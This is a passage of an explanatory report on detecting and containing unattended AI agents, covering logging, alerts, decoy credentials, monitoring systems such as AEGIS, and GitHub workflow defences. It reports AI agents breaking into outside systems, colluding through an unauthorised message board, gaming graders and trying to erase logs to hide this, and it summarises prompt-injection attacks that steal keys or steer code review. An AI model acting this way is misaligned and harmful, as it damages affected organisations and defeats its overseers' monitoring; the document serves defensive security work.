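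The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had the same problem on a larger scale. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. These agents had a large allowance of computing time and nobody to stop them. A person watching an agent fail for hours would probably have given up on the task.

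### Actions that look routine

Security tools often look for intruders, but an agent is allowed to be in the system and acts through a login its owner gave it. OpenAI had given its test agents a shared login for the package server, and the agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. The server recorded permitted users writing permitted files. Because many runs shared the login, nobody could tell from it alone which agent had written what.

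The affected organisations had a similar difficulty. At Hugging Face, the agents first used credentials that real users had accidentally exposed online, so their early activity came from accounts that Hugging Face had reason to trust. The Medicare agent sent its instructions through the portal's public interface, which researchers use every day for ordinary requests. When the Australian government announced that break-in, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". Someone reading the logs would have had to pick out one bad visit among many harmless ones by the same kind of visitor.

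The alerts that did reach OpenAI's staff came from behaviour that was unusual for the login, such as scanning the network or making odd requests about identities and permissions, and from a server that had stopped working. Agents that had kept to normal volumes of activity and familiar commands might have gone unnoticed for longer. The prompt injection attacks on GitHub fit that description, because an agent that leaks a stolen key posts a comment as it does every day, and only the text is different.

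### Evidence that disappears

When the platform discards a runner at the end of a pipeline job, the files the agent wrote, the programs it started and the exact text it received can disappear unless the workflow has saved them elsewhere. The log survives, but it contains only what somebody chose to print. This makes trouble harder to notice and to prove afterwards. In the Cline case, for example, the published evidence still doesn't include the injection that most people believe started the attack.

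Discarding the machine is normally good for security because it removes any malware left there, but it also destroys the traces an investigator needs. Agents may destroy traces too. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide from the grader how they had got an answer. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors actually used, presumably because the agents couldn't access them.

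Even when logs exist, they may not be kept long enough. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Some intruders stay for nearly 400 days, so the record of how they got in is gone by the time anyone looks for it.

The Medicare break-in came close to that limit. Services Australia's staff read OpenAI's email 84 days after the event and confirmed the flaw on day 88. If the agency had kept its logs for 90 days, staff would then have had two days left to save the relevant ones. By day 97, when the public heard about the break-in, it would have been too late to save them.

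OpenAI had kept its own records, so it could find the June break-in when it looked in August, and it is now searching runs that go back to November 2025. A small project with an issue-sorting bot is unlikely to have comparable records.

### Jobs that report success

Most automated jobs report whether they finished, and people tend to look only at the ones that failed. But an agent can finish its task by doing something forbidden. The Medicare agent found the data it was supposed to find. On 19 July, three minutes before OpenAI's responders began to stop the runs, an agent that had taken over part of the test environment submitted a correct answer, which made its run a success by the test's measure.

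OpenAI found an earlier example in the training of the models involved. It had asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the answer and received full credit. Training reinforces whatever earns credit, so the credit hid the behaviour and also made it more likely to recur. An ordinary pipeline doesn't retrain its model in this way, but its owner may still leave the agent's permissions unchanged after a bad run because everything seems to work.

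An agent's failure to find something is even harder to notice. When a code-review agent misses a serious flaw, it reports no problems, just as it would for code that had none. Suppose five of every 100 changes contain a serious flaw and the agent normally catches four, so its owner sees four warnings and 96 clean reports. If an attacker uses a hostile instruction file to suppress one warning, the owner sees three warnings and 97 clean reports, which is well within the normal variation. No program has crashed, and the owner may learn of the flaw only when someone exploits it.

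People's decisions can also fail without any immediate sign. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that the run could continue, nothing showed them straight away that this was a mistake. They got a chance to reconsider a week later only because the agents had overloaded the server and it failed.

### More runs than anyone can read

One person can follow one chat, but a company may start thousands of unattended runs a day and have only a handful of people to check them. If someone reads the traces of 20 of 1,000 daily runs, picked at random, a single bad run has a 98% chance of going unread.

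Reading a sample of runs is a reasonable way to find a badly written prompt that affects many runs, but a poor way to find one successful attack. Someone who reads 20 runs a day will find a bad one after about five days on average if one run in 100 goes wrong, and after about 50 days if one in 1,000 does.

OpenAI is searching its old runs, which number in the billions according to Information Age. A person reading one run a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years to read a billion. OpenAI uses models to read them instead. In the week before the Australian hearing, it put the cost at more than US$500,000 a day, with about 7,000 dedicated processors working through roughly 50 petabytes of data. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company expects the work to take months.

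Automatic monitoring reduces how much a person has to read, but someone still has to decide what each alert means, as OpenAI's staff had to do in June. Starting more agents doesn't by itself give the company more people to do this.

### How long human intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's yearly figures on dwell time provide a rough comparison. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends in an organisation's systems before the organisation finds out. Kutscher reports a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) links the increase to intruders who hide in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which typically lack standard monitoring tools.

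The closest equivalent for the OpenAI incidents is how long each organisation took to learn that the agents had entered its systems. Hugging Face took at most five days. The agents controlled OpenAI's own package server for nine days, from 26 June to 5 July, before responders realised it, although the responders had received an alert about related activity on the second day. Services Australia learned after 84 days, and only because OpenAI told it.

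Two of these three figures are below Mandiant's median, so they don't show that agents go unnoticed for longer than human intruders, and three cases are too few to settle the question anyway. Mandiant's figure also comes from organisations that had break-ins serious enough to investigate, and most of them were dealing with criminals or spies who were trying to hide. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders, yet the agents still went unnoticed for days, which is not very reassuring.

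Kutscher gives a much higher median dwell time, 122 days, for spies and North Korean IT workers. The IT workers get remote jobs under false identities, so their employers give them valid logins and expect to see them at work. This makes them a closer comparison for an agent than an intruder who breaks in. Their long dwell times support the idea that a valid login delays detection, though these workers also take care to avoid suspicion.

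An agent can do more harm than a person in the same time before detection, because it can act faster. At 20 actions a minute, an agent takes 403,200 actions in 14 days. But human attackers also automate their work. Kutscher reports that in 2022, a criminal group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to another group. By 2025, the median time was 22 seconds.

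In Mandiant's investigations, 52% of organisations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, up from 43% in 2024. The rest presumably heard from someone else, as Services Australia did. Owners of unattended agents may therefore learn about trouble from an outsider, whose message needs to reach someone who will read it.

### What the known cases leave out

Researchers can measure these delays only for incidents that somebody found. If nobody ever notices an agent's break-in, it has no detection date, so the longest delays are missing. The shortest are probably missing too, because a company that stops an agent after two minutes has little reason to announce it. The true average delay could therefore be longer or shorter than the average for known cases.

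Retrospective searches also distort the figures because the measured delay depends on when the search begins. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in after 54 days because it began searching its old runs in the summer. If the break-in had happened in January, the same search would have found it after about seven months. The delay is therefore little evidence of how hard the break-in was to spot. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents but hasn't published detection dates for most of those cases.

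Public announcements are an even weaker guide to when trouble was noticed. OpenAI has said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by models, so each company decides when to report it and what to include. Google confirmed Gemini's May actions in September, and it could have spent nearly all of the time in between either unaware of them or investigating them.

Several of the incidents also happened in tests or training, with safeguards switched off. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used the same kind of test to measure how often a model attacked systems outside its task. Using the harness and instructions from OpenAI's public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary company's agent will break into other systems. They are better evidence about detection, because a company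 that runs an agent overnight also has to spot trouble when nobody has read the agent's steps and its logins are valid, usually with fewer people.

Most of the detail about OpenAI's agents comes from OpenAI. The company brought in METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, but Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore didn't cover the warnings in May and June or the final alert. METR (2026) says that OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, which greatly strengthened their work. In a September letter to OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) said he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

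These incidents also have no matched group of attended runs for comparison. To measure how much delay comes from the absence of a user, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks, have a person watch half of them, and record how long each problem took to come to light. Those people might also miss problems, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command shown on their screens.

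## Records and alerts that replace a watching user

The owner of an unattended agent can't watch every step, but software can record the steps and alert someone when one looks wrong. Alerts let people notice trouble sooner, and records let the owner work out afterwards what the agent read, what it did and which credentials to replace.

### What a useful trace holds

Someone investigating a bad run needs to know who supplied the text that reached the agent. The trace, the ordered record of the run, should begin with the event that triggered the run, the time, the account behind it and a copy of that text. A link to the post isn't enough, because the author can edit or delete the post. The public evidence in the Cline case doesn't include the text, so the attacker's route is still inferred.

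The harness also loads text that isn't in the trigger, such as instruction files, so the trace should list each of these files with its source and a hash of its contents. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. If a review bot loads a CLAUDE.md whose hash doesn't match the copy on the project's main branch, the contributor may have written the loaded version.

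Recorded version numbers matter most when a vendor announces a flaw. For example, an owner can search for every run that used Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and check those runs first.

The trace should record the tool name, arguments and result of each tool call. The arguments distinguish an agent that uses `read_file` to open a bug report template from one that uses it to open a password file. The result shows whether the call worked and may contain the hostile text, since agents often fetch web pages and comments partway through a run.

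The trace should also record which network addresses the run contacted, which credentials it used and how much it cost. After a theft, the owner can use the list of credentials to see what to replace. Cline deleted the wrong npm token, and a record of which token each workflow used could have made that mistake less likely.

### One identity for each run

Every log entry should include a run identifier, so that an investigator can separate one run's steps from those of thousands of others. This works only in logs that the owner controls, because GitHub or a cloud provider records which login made a request but doesn't receive the owner's run identifier. If 1,000 runs a day share one token, a harmful request in GitHub's log could have come from any of them. OpenAI had this problem with the login that its test agents shared.

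An owner can give each run its own short-lived credential and record which run received it. The owner can then trace an entry in an outside log to one run and revoke that run's credential without stopping the others.

GitLab gives the agents in its pipelines a composite identity, which combines a service account with a human user. This helps an investigator distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. The composite identity doesn't identify the stranger whose code the agent was reviewing, so the trace has to record that person separately.

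### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own log can hide what it did, and some of OpenAI's models tried to alter theirs. After each step, the harness should immediately send the log entry to another machine, using a credential that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. If the harness waits until the end of the run, a crash can destroy the whole record.

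A hash chain makes later tampering easier to detect. The hash of each entry eₙ also depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

If someone changes entry 40 in a hash-chained log of 100 entries, hashes 40 to 100 no longer match. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate them, so the owner has to keep copies of recent hashes elsewhere. If someone deletes the last ten entries, the remaining hashes still match, so the owner has to know how many entries there should be to notice the deletion.

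A log can also be incomplete from the start. The harness normally writes the trace, so an agent that takes control of the harness can leave events out of it. A monitor in the operating system records which files a process opens, whatever the harness reports. But it can't show which text led the agent to open them, so an investigator benefits from both records.

### A short trace in OpenTelemetry's format

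OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its traces consist of spans, each of which covers one operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span for running an agent. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

The table shows part of an invented trace from a bug-sorting bot that has been steered by a hostile bug report. The bot's owner would have to add the fields that begin with `run.`, because they aren't in the conventions.

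| Span | Field | Value | Recorded by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent issue-sorter` | `gen_ai.agent.version` | 2026-09-14 | Yes |
| | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | run-48213 | Yes |
| | `gen_ai.request.model` | claude-haiku-4-5 | Yes |
| | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 61,200 | Yes |
| | `gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens` | 45,000 | Yes |
| | `run.trigger` | Issue 512 opened | Owner's field |
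| | `run.trigger_author` | new-user-77 | Owner's field |
| | `run.instruction_file_hash` | CLAUDE.md: 9c1e… | Owner's field |
| | `run.credential` | github-token-48213 | Owner's field |
| `execute_tool read_issue` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Issue 512 | No |
| `execute_tool read_file` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | A credentials file | No |
| | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | [secret removed] | No |
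| `execute_tool post_comment` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Text of the comment | No |
| | `run.destination` | api.github.com | Owner's field |

The owner's fields are necessary because OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which lists the standard fields, has none for the trigger's author, the instruction files or the credentials. The agent span can include a server address, but it is the model provider's address, not those of the sites the agent's tools contacted.

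There is no standard field for cost either, so the owner has to calculate it from the token counts. The input count includes tokens from the provider's cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price of $4 per million, the 61,200 input tokens in this run, 45,000 of them cached, cost $0.08. Applying the normal price to all of them would give $0.24.

These field names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marks them as in development, and had made no official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry has already replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert that searches for an old name can stop working without producing an error, so someone should test the alerts after each update.

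Owners don't have to build all of this themselves, because Claude Code can export data in this format and fills in many of the fields, according to Honeycomb, a monitoring software vendor. Honeycomb also advises developers to mark the parent span as failed when a tool call fails. This makes it easier to find a run that finished normally after the harness had refused several of its actions.

### The privacy cost of storing prompts

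By default, the trace above would lack its most useful entries. OpenTelemetry makes tool arguments and results optional. Software that follows it should not record instructions, user messages or model outputs unless someone turns this on, because they are often long and sensitive. Without the arguments, the trace shows only that the agent read an issue, read a file and posted a comment, which could be a normal run.

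Recording everything creates privacy and security risks. Prompts and tool results can contain customers' emails, private code and medical or financial details. People who write to a company may not know that an agent reads their messages, let alone that a log stores them. The log may also contain any credential that the agent read, so someone who breaks into the log could steal the credential without attacking the agent.

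The harness can reduce this last risk by replacing each secret it knows about with a label. The label still shows that the agent read a secret. GitLab redacts secrets from its pipeline agents' text with Gitleaks, a credential scanner. Neither method is reliable if the agent encodes the secret or leaves out part of it, as it did in Microsoft's test of the Claude Code Action.

Long runs also take up a lot of storage, because the input field holds the whole history sent to the model. The run in the earlier example starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, so its history reaches 118,000 tokens by the last of its 50 model calls. If every call's span contains the full history, the log stores 3.45 million tokens, about 29 times as much.

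When volume or privacy is a concern in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message text separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. The owner can then give engineers access to timings and tool names without letting them read people's messages.

Separate storage also lets the owner delete the text sooner than the rest. This protects privacy, but someone investigating months later will see that the agent opened a credentials file but not why. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text from runs that raised an alert and delete other text after a few weeks, though this doesn't help when a run caused harm without raising an alert.

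### Four kinds of alert

The simplest alert fires when a run does something that isn't on a list of the bot's normal actions. A bug-sorting bot, for example, reads issues, adds labels, posts comments, and contacts GitHub and the model provider. If it installs a package or contacts a file-sharing site, someone should find out why. Even if the harness refuses such actions, the attempts are worth an alert because they suggest that something has steered the agent. An alert based on a record kept separately from the harness can also reveal that the harness has failed to enforce its own list, as happened with Gemini CLI in yolo mode.

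A decoy credential looks like a real key but gives access to nothing. The owner leaves it in a file or an environment variable, and the service that issued it reports any attempt to use it. No legitimate program needs the key, so false alarms are rare, although a security scanner that tests every key it finds could cause one. Decoys are useful on developers' machines as well as on runners. Most of the large organisations that Wiz contacted after the Nx attack hadn't known they were affected, and a decoy among the stolen files could have warned some of them.

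A decoy raises an alert only when a thief tries to use it, which may be weeks after the theft. The harness can sometimes detect the leak earlier by searching outgoing comments for the decoy's exact text. A decoy does not help if the thief takes only a real key or if the agent leaks a private document, as in GitLost.

Alerts on cost and duration catch runs that do far more work than usual. If the owner sets the limit at the 99th percentile of past runs, 1,000 healthy runs a day will produce about ten false alarms. A higher limit, such as five times the normal cost, produces fewer false alarms and would still catch most runs that have got out of control. It wouldn't catch an attacker who starts many ordinary runs. A thousand bug reports that cost $0.15 each to process add up to $150, so the owner also needs an alert on the hourly total.

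A long run can be a sign of trouble even when its cost doesn't matter. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join their unauthorised message board the longer they had worked.

The fourth kind of alert goes off when an expected signal doesn't arrive. Each run reports to a separate service when it finishes, and the service alerts someone if the report is late. This catches crashed runs, timers that no longer start and intruders who have turned off the logging. For a bot started by events such as new GitHub issues, the service can compare the number of new issues with the number of finished runs.

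The final report should include some evidence of the work, such as the number of issues the bot labelled. In the tests by Nakibly and Babo, Claude Opus 5.5 often returned no answer, and a signal that meant only "finished" might not have distinguished those runs from successful ones.

### The base-rate problem

An owner could also scan incoming text for hostile instructions. The difficulty is that almost none of the text on GitHub is an attack. Suppose a detector catches a share s of attacks and wrongly flags a share f of harmless items. If a share p of all items are attacks, the number of false alarms for each true one is

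f × (1 − p) / (s × p)

Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million items. At that rate, even a detector that caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless items would raise about 3,500 false alarms for every attack it caught.

The detector would find 41 of the 43 attacks among the roughly 143 million items in their search, but it would also raise 143,000 false alarms. A person who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 60 working weeks. Even if the detector caught every attack, it would still raise about 3,300 false alarms for each true one. To reduce that to one false alarm for each true one, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 3.5 million.

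The overall base rate understates how often attacks occur in a project that attackers have singled out. If one item in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector would raise about one false alarm for each true alarm, and a maintainer could easily check both. Text detectors are therefore more useful for a project like Gemini CLI, which received several attacks in a few months, than for the average project.

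Many false alarms are also tolerable if they don't interrupt anything. GitLab has a setting that records suspected prompt injections without blocking them, and it is the default on GitLab.com. An investigator who already has another reason to examine a run can then use these records. Privacy is again a concern, because any setting other than "no checks" can send prompt data to a third party.

### Why rules on actions can do better

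A rule that checks the bot's actions is more likely to reach a very low false alarm rate than a detector that checks the text of bug reports. Millions of people write whatever they like in those reports, including ordinary discussions of prompt injection that a text detector might flag. A bug-sorting bot does far fewer kinds of things, and its owner chose most of them. If an update makes the bot use a new tool, the same false alarm may appear in a hundred runs, but the owner can fix it with one change to the rule.

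A rule on actions also flags an attack only if it changes what the agent does or tries to do. Reviewers therefore don't have to examine hostile posts that the model refused to follow, as they would if they scanned text. The same rule can catch an agent that exceeds its task without an attacker, which a text detector cannot find.

A code review bot can work with a narrow set of tools. One of GitLab's example configurations splits the review between two agents. The first has six tools for reading and searching, and the second has only one, which posts a comment. An attempt by either agent to run a shell command would be unusual.

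Several of the attacks described earlier included an action that a simple rule could have caught.

| Attack | Unusual action | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cline's issue bot, as adnanthekhan tested it | Installed a package | A bug-sorting bot never installs software |
| GitLost | Read a private repository | The bot reads only the project where the issue is |
| Microsoft's test on the Claude Code Action | Opened a file in /proc | The bot reads only the project's files |
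| Meged's use of Hugging Face download counts | Fetched files from Hugging Face | The bot contacts only GitHub and the model provider |
| GitInject's manipulated review | None | None |

These rules are easier to write in hindsight, and an owner who had thought of them in advance might have blocked the actions outright. The last row shows a more basic limitation, which is that rules on actions can't detect a bot that takes only its usual actions but gives the wrong answer.

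General-purpose agents are harder to monitor this way. A coding agent may have good reason to install packages, read unfamiliar files and visit many websites, so a rule against any of these would cause constant false alarms. The owner can still set rules for each task, but someone has to write them, or a model has to infer them and may get them wrong.

### Measured results from AEGIS

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this kind on agents in research computing clusters, where many users share machines and storage. Its system, AEGIS, gives each agent a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and limits how much data it may read and send. A monitor in the Linux kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, starts a program or uses the network. Every second, the monitor sends a signed summary to a separate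 program, which checks the summary against the profile.

The researchers built four attacks. One hid instructions in a shared data file, another used a temporary folder that two users' jobs had in common, and a third came through a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent left data in a shared folder for a second agent to send out.

On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three attempts. The median delay was about half a second, mainly because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval between checks. With a check every ten seconds, the delay was five seconds.

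Detection in half a second is much faster than the days or weeks in the 2026 incidents, but a key can still leak in that time. Before AEGIS detected them, the attacks had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. A classic GitHub access token has 40 characters, so even the smallest of these leaks could have contained one. The alert would have let the owner revoke it quickly.

To measure false alarms, Li and colleagues ran AEGIS on six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total, including one in which two agents had permission to share files. It raised no alerts. With so few actions, the Wilson interval still allows a false alarm rate of up to 8.4%, which would mean 84 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. The true rate is probably much lower, but the test can't show that it is low enough to be useful when attacks are very rare.

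On recorded versions of the four attacks, three defences simpler than AEGIS (a filter on outgoing data, a log of file access and a strict sandbox) each caught two. A fourth, which looked for unusual behaviour by each agent separately, caught none. AEGIS detected the cooperating agents because one wrote to a location that the other read soon afterwards. OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages in a similar way, but through a package server, whereas AEGIS watches files.

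Li and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence, so it is unsurprising that the two matched well. In the tests on four recorded attacks, AEGIS caught three without its optional search for known attack text, which is off by default, and all four with it. Rules about file locations alone caught none.

The overhead was modest. Comparing the summaries with the profiles once a second used about 0.04% of the processor's time. The kernel monitor made opening a file 24% slower and reading one 28% slower, but only in tests that did nothing else.

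A team that controls its own servers could use the same approach outside research computing. It isn't an option for a hosted agent like Deep Research, because customers can't install a monitor on the provider's machines. AEGIS also won't raise an alert for an action that the profile wrongly permits, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

A model can also review traces and may detect problems that no rule covers. But it can miss a harmful action or flag a harmless one, and hostile text in the trace can mislead both the agent and the reviewing model. The model's approval is useful evidence about a run, but the owner still needs other checks.

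### Wrong judgments that leave no trace

When a code-review agent misses a flaw, its tool calls may all be normal. The owner can measure how often it misses flaws by mixing seeded cases, which are code changes with a known flaw, with real changes. The agent shouldn't be able to tell which changes are seeded, or good results on them will be weak evidence of how well it reviews the real ones.

If a reviewer normally catches 80% of serious flaws and its owner submits 20 cases seeded with such flaws each month, it should catch about 16. If the owner investigates whenever it catches 12 or fewer, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the true rate has fallen to 40%, the first month's test has a 98% chance of triggering an investigation.

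This works for lasting problems, such as a worse model, a poisoned memory or a changed instruction file on the main branch. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists gradual degradation among the problems monitoring must detect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating evaluations on a schedule and after any change to the model, tools or policies.

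Seeded cases in separate pull requests won't reveal a hostile instruction file that affects only one review. An owner could instead add a known flaw to a temporary copy of the change under review. If the reviewer misses a flaw it would normally catch, a person should read the whole change. Airports test their staff similarly, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. The method would make reviews longer and more expensive. An attacker could also evade it by telling the reviewer to excuse only one particular flaw, because the reviewer would still report the planted one.

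People can also review a sample of the agent's clean reports. Suppose 97 of 100 changes receive clean reports and two of those hide a serious flaw. A person who reviews 20 of the 97 at random has a 37% chance of picking at least one of the two, and still has to recognise the flaw. The odds improve if the reviewer mostly picks risky changes, such as those that affect logins or edit an instruction file, and adds some random ones to catch unexpected problems.

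The person should examine the code before reading the agent's report, because the report may be misleading, as in NVIDIA's test of Codex.

### What guidance and law require

No single rule requires the owner of every unattended agent to keep a trace. The main documents specify different levels of detail for traces and bind different parties.

| Document | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
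| OWASP's list for agentic applications | Continuous logging, a baseline of normal behaviour and alerts on departures from it | Nobody |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Monitoring of systems in use and plans for incidents | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Systems that can record events automatically | Providers of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Keeping those logs for at least six months | The same providers, for logs they control |
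| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Keeping those logs for at least six months | Organisations that use high-risk systems, for logs they control |

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce a list of ten risks, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and poisoned memory. They describe it as the work of hundreds of contributors. The list has no legal force, although a customer could make it part of a contract.

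Graylog's *What is the OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI* summarises the advice on hijacked goals. Owners should log what the agent does, track its goals and tool use, and raise an alert when either departs from the usual pattern. They should also periodically simulate attempts to change the agent's goal, another use for seeded tests. Graylog sells log management software, so it has an interest in this advice.

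The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, are also voluntary. NIST's 2026 request for information about agent security asked for evidence and ideas but created no duties.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its logging rules cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Syed and colleagues explain that the classification depends on what a system is for, not on whether it is an agent. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that sorts bug reports would not. A company can therefore run an agent with powerful credentials in its build pipeline without having to keep logs under these rules.

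The logging rules don't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. For most systems, it doesn't specify fields such as prompts, tool arguments or credentials. Syed and colleagues point out that the Act's oversight and transparency rules are easier to apply to one automated decision than to an agent that makes hundreds or thousands of linked ones. They also note that agents' audit logs have no widely accepted standard. A provider could probably comply with Article 12 and still leave an investigator without the text that steered the agent.

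The six-month minimum is twice the 90 days that many organisations keep logs. It would have covered the 84 days before Services Australia's staff learned of the Medicare break-in, but not the full length of the longest intrusions in Mandiant's report, which lasted nearly 400 days. Keeping logs longer increases the privacy risk, and the EU's data protection law limits how long an organisation may keep logs that contain personal data.

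## Limits that work without a person

An unattended agent needs limits that software enforces without waiting for a person. If an alert goes off at 3 a.m. and the maintainer wakes up at 8, an agent that takes 20 actions a minute can take another 6,000 in between. Some limits apply to every run, such as an access token with few permissions. Others take effect when something goes wrong, such as a rule that stops the agent and revokes its tokens.

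### Credentials that do little and expire soon

A credential's scope and lifetime determine what a thief can do with it and for how long. A bug-sorting bot needs a token that can read and edit the issues of one project. Someone who steals that token can vandalise the issues but can't change the code or read the company's other projects. GitHub gives every workflow a token automatically, but a team that wants an agent to work across repositories has to create another one, so somebody has usually decided to grant broad access.

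In *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, Haulos lists narrowly scoped tokens that expire among the precautions. If Cline's npm token had expired after an hour, it would have been useless by the time someone published the unauthorised release.

A short token lifetime doesn't help while the token is valid, and a program can use a stolen token within seconds. It also doesn't protect the private documents that an agent can read, because a leaked document can still be read after the token expires.

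A safer arrangement keeps the credential away from the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product involved in GitLost, does this. A separate container holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests to the model's provider, and another holds the credentials for the agent's tools. A steered agent can't print a key it never receives, but it can still use the key indirectly. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the container with the model key doesn't separately check which program inside the agent's container is calling. So an attacker who controls the agent may still be able to run up the owner's bill.

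### Sandboxes, egress rules and tool allowlists

A sandbox limits which files and processes an agent can reach. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the runner's disk and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent can use the installed compilers, but it can't alter the runner's software or find credentials in the covered folders. It can still read everything the job needs, including the project's code. A sandbox restricts only the programs inside it, and Microsoft got the Anthropic key through a tool that ran outside. Tight sandboxes take work to set up because many coding agents break without full access to the machine.

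Egress rules limit where data can go. GitHub's firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that accepts only approved domains, so the agent can't send a key to the attacker's own server. The rule doesn't stop data from leaking through a public comment or Meged's trick with download counts, since both use approved sites. A bot may read issues and post comments on the same domain, so a domain rule can't allow one and block the other. GitHub handles this by giving the agent read-only tools for its site.

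A tool allowlist limits an application to named operations, but it does not prevent harmful uses of the tools it permits. A tool that reads a harmless README can also read a credentials file, so the list should restrict each tool's arguments as well.

### Caps on time and money

A time cap stops a run that is stuck or has strayed from its task, but it doesn't prevent an agent from posting a key in its first minute.

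A spending cap limits the bill for a run, and GitHub lets owners of its agentic workflows set one. An attacker can still start many runs. If each run can cost at most $0.50 and the system starts at most 40 an hour, the owner can lose $20 an hour, or $480 a day. With an additional daily cap of $50, the attacker would use up the day's budget in two and a half hours.

Per-account quotas make this harder. If each account can start three runs a day, the attacker needs 34 accounts to use up the $50. The owner can also reserve part of the budget for the project's members, so strangers can't use all of it.

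*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of reusable safeguards for agents, recommends limiting both incoming requests and outgoing calls. It also includes the circuit breaker, software that stops calling a service after repeated failures. This keeps an agent from spending money on retries all night when the model's provider has a fault.

### Automatic suspension

Automatic suspension connects an alert to an action. A useful sequence is:

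1. Turn off the trigger, so that no new runs start.
2. Revoke the credentials of the suspicious run, then check that the services refuse them.
3. Stop the agent and cut its network access.
4. Save the trace and hold back any output that hasn't gone out yet.
5. Tell a person, and wait for that person to turn the bot on again.

Revoking the token comes before stopping the agent because a thief with a copy can use it without the agent. Checking that the token no longer works also matters, since Cline believed for days that it had revoked a token that was still valid.

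OpenAI's responders took hours to begin shutting down the test in July. Software could have begun within seconds, but it would also have suspended tests that were only doing what OpenAI had asked.

False alarms do more harm when they stop the work. A rule that wrongly fires on one run in 1,000 would suspend a bot with 1,000 daily runs about once a day, and the bot might stay off all night. An attacker could also trip the rule on purpose to shut down the bot. The response should therefore depend on how reliable the signal is. The use of a decoy credential is good reason to suspend everything. An alert from a text detector justifies holding back one run's output or blocking one request. GitLab offers blocking as a stricter alternative to logging suspected injections.

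Suspension can't retrieve a private document that has already left.

### What GitInject's countermeasures stopped

Isbarov and colleagues measured how well several limits stop attacks in real GitHub workflows, and how the limits affect ordinary work. They used the nine GitInject attacks that arrive through a pull request. Four steal credentials, four manipulate the reviewer's judgment, and one is denial of wallet. They also gave the agents five harmless review tasks, such as finding missing tests or outdated documentation, and ran each attack and task five times under each configuration.

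| Configuration | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that worked | What still worked |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No countermeasure | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | Everything |
| Checkout credential not saved | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four judgment attacks, theft of the Gemini API key, denial of wallet |
| Restricted tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four judgment attacks, denial of wallet |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Token theft and judgment attack through the pull request's description, denial of wallet |
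| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None of these nine |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All nine, though the agent can't merge the change |
| First three measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | Judgment attack through the description, denial of wallet |
| Those three plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None of these nine |

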